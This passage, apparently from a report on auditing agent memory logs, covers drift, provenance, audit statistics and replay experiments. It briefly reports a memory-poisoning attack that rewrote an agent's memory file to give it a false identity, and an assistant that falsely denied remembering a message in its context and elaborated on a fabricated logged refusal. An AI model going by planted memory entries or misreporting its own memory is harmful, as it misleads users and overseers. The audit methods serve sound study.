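The raw log shows whether the information was ever there, which is the most basic question. Like AgingBench's method for locating faults, *MemGuard* (2026) looks for a missing answer first in the memory store and then in the original conversation.

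An incomplete log can make accurate entries look false. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) checked 2,050 memory entries that ChatGPT wrote about real users. A judging model rated 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Some of these entries probably came from files that users had uploaded, which the model couldn't see. In one case, the user uploaded a file and asked for a cover letter, and the entry recorded the user's name.

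The log also has to separate what people and tools supplied from what the model wrote. *One Success Isn't Reliability* notes, in an audit of simulated users (2026), that once an unsupported claim is in the conversation, a checker can label a later repetition of it as grounded. The ChatGPT audit ran a similar risk. Its average support rating rose from 3.4 out of 5, when the judge saw only the latest message, to 4.25 with the fullest history, but that history included earlier memory entries, so a false entry could have counted as support for a later one.

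Saved versions show where an error arose. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) checked individual claims after each step in chains of two or three models, because the final text alone can't show which model introduced an error. In the three-model chains, the hallucination score fell from 0.42 to 0.27, but accuracy also fell, from 78.9% to 76.9%. An audit should therefore count the true entries lost as well as the false ones added.

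Some systems already keep much of this. According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, every change to one of its memory stores creates a version that nobody can edit, linked to the session that made the change. The service may delete older versions after 30 days, though it always keeps the recent versions of an entry still in use. An entry that the agent rewrites often could therefore lose its day-1 text before day 60 unless the operator exports it.

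Records of sources are less common, and consolidation can erase them. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) recommend that each entry carry its origin, the changes made to it, a date, and a link to the decisions it influenced. Only 27 of the 435 works they reviewed offered any way to undo the effects of a bad entry.

### Did the world change, or the memory?

A true entry can become false even if nobody edits it. *MemShift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulated a year of a person's emails, calendar and other records, from which models derived entries such as a list of "important contacts". The person defined these as people with at least a certain number of one-off meetings in a recent period. The list can go out of date when somebody cancels a meeting, the person changes the definition, or an old meeting drops out of the period. In one set of tests, the passage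 of time alone caused 72 of the 1,168 changes in correct answers.

An auditor of a real log can use the raw records and the definition in force on each date to work out what the entry should have said. If the correct value changed and the entry didn't, the entry is outdated. If the correct value stayed the same and the entry moved away from it, the memory drifted. If both changed, the auditor has to check whether they still match.

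Checking an entry's listed sources doesn't catch every change. If Dev becomes an important contact, the old entry is wrong, although none of the meetings it cites has changed. A system that monitored only the cited records missed 16.9% of the changes after ordinary updates, mostly for this reason.

The log should also show whether the system noticed a change. If m is the share of changes it missed, r the share of noticed changes after which the new value was right, and a the share of missed ones that were right anyway, then

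accuracy on changed entries = (1 − m) × r + m × a

After some definitions changed, a memory system with no change detection had the right values for 7.5% of the affected entries. With detection added, the system detected nearly every change, but only 6.7% of the affected entries were right because a small model calculated the new values badly. When exact calculation replaced the model, every recalculated value was right.

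At least 97% of correct answers survived a change of model in these tests. Most of the failures were in entries that required a calculation, so those are the ones to check first. AgingBench found larger losses when a new model took over a notebook or summary, which is a good reason to log the date of every switch.

### A worked audit

Suppose an auditor draws 200 entries at random from the memory as it stood on day 1 and finds that 12 lack support in the raw log. Of another 200 from day 60, 30 lack support. (All the figures in this audit are invented.) The share has risen from 6% to 15%, or by 9 points. The standard error of the difference is

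√(0.06 × 0.94/200 + 0.15 × 0.85/200) ≈ 0.030

and 1.96 times this is about 6 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 3 to 15 points. The rise is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Halving the width of the interval would take four times as many entries.

This calculation assumes that the entries are independent, which the AI Village's fault reports were not, because many of them came from a single misdiagnosis. If 200 entries carry only as much information as 100 independent ones, the interval widens and runs from about 0.6 to 17 points.

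The auditor can also make mistakes. In *Reclaim Evaluation*, a 2026 paper on lossy memory, two labellers sorted 50 real conversations by whether the content carried forward had a compact, checkable source. They agreed on only half, little better than chance. Mixing the two samples and hiding the dates would at least stop the auditor from judging day 60 more harshly. If the auditor's error rates are then the same for both days, the reported rise will usually be smaller than the true one. For instance, an auditor who rejects 5% of sound entries and misses 20% of unsupported ones would report a 9-point rise when the true rise was 12 points.

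Even if the share of unsupported entries had certainly risen, that wouldn't establish that old entries had decayed. Suppose 80 of the day-60 entries date from day 1 and 6 of them (7.5%) lack support, while 24 of the 120 newer entries (20%) do. The rate for the older entries is then close to where it started. The saved versions would show whether the 24 newer entries were wrong when the agent first wrote them or became wrong in later rewrites. Only errors introduced in rewrites would be drift within the entries.

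The dates of corrections matter for predicting how the share of false entries will change. In the simple model of accumulation from the start, a rise from 6% to 15% fits an error rate of about 0.17% a day with no corrections, but it fits equally well with a rate of 1.8% a day if somebody corrects a tenth of the false entries daily. After another 60 days, about 23% of entries would be false in the first case and still 15% in the second.

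### Runs that would show the cause

An audit can show that support fell, but finding out why takes comparison runs. The simplest approach is to test each model with each version of the memory, using fixed probes whose correct answers haven't changed. Suppose the day-1 model scores 95% with the day-1 memory and 84% with the day-60 memory, while the current model scores 94% and 83%. Changing the memory lowers the score by 11 points and changing the model lowers it by one, so the memory is the main problem. As in AgingBench, the researchers should run the probes on frozen copies of the memory.

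To learn what damaged the memory, they could restore the day-1 store and replay the logged messages and tool results several times, changing one thing in each set of runs:

- If the rise disappears when the agent can add entries but not rewrite them, rewriting caused it.
- If it disappears when the agent writes each summary from the raw log, the agent was probably copying errors from its older summaries.
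- If removing the 12 unsupported entries on day 1 prevents many more than 12 later ones, early errors were producing new ones.

In a replay, the logged user asks the same questions even if the agent's answers change, a weakness the planted-error experiment avoided. Replays can therefore isolate the memory route, but studying the question route requires a simulated user or a live trial in which different users get different versions of the agent.

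### Two public records

A 22-day record of three agents from February 2026 has some of what such a log needs. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that each agent kept a long-term memory file called MEMORY.md and daily notes that it could add to but not rewrite. The agents wrote those notes themselves, so only the separate session logs can serve as the raw log. Agents of Chaos' *Memory Dashboard* (2026) shows 707 edits to the agents' text files over 335 sessions, including 71 to MEMORY.md.

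Saved versions of a memory file can show when it changed. One agent, Ash, had a normal memory file on 4 February. In an attack on 11 February, somebody took over its identity, and two versions written ten minutes apart both call the agent "Amber". Ash got its name back in another session, but the record of that session contains no overwrite of MEMORY.md. The log shows when the false identity was in the file, but not how, or whether, anyone repaired the file.

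The number of edits doesn't measure drift either, since all 71 writes could be improvements. An auditor would have to check the entries against the session logs. Those logs are evidently good enough to expose mistakes, because the *Suggestions* page of Agents of Chaos lists statements in the project's own paper that the logs contradict.

The other record is much smaller but includes the full text the model received. A developer who runs a homemade assistant with a memory store searched 88 calls for replies in which the assistant denied remembering anything. The search found two, and one was a false alarm. In the other, the developer mentioned finishing a course, and the assistant replied that it hadn't known and had no memory of earlier conversations. The context for that reply included the developer's message about the course from six days earlier.

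This log shows that the message was saved and retrieved, which a record of the replies alone couldn't show. It doesn't show why the model didn't use the message. The model may have missed it in a long context, or it may have repeated a stock phrase about having no memory. Because the developer saved the whole prompt, anyone with access could rerun the call many times with the memories moved or labelled differently.

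The same log also shows an error caused by the logging software. That morning the software had recorded a refusal that never happened, and the assistant had accepted it as its own memory and added details. The developer corrected the record in the afternoon.

One denial in 88 calls is a minimum, because the search may have missed denials worded differently. It also can't show drift, because the developer counted all the calls together. To look for a trend, the developer would need to read a random sample of calls from each month and compare the denial rates.
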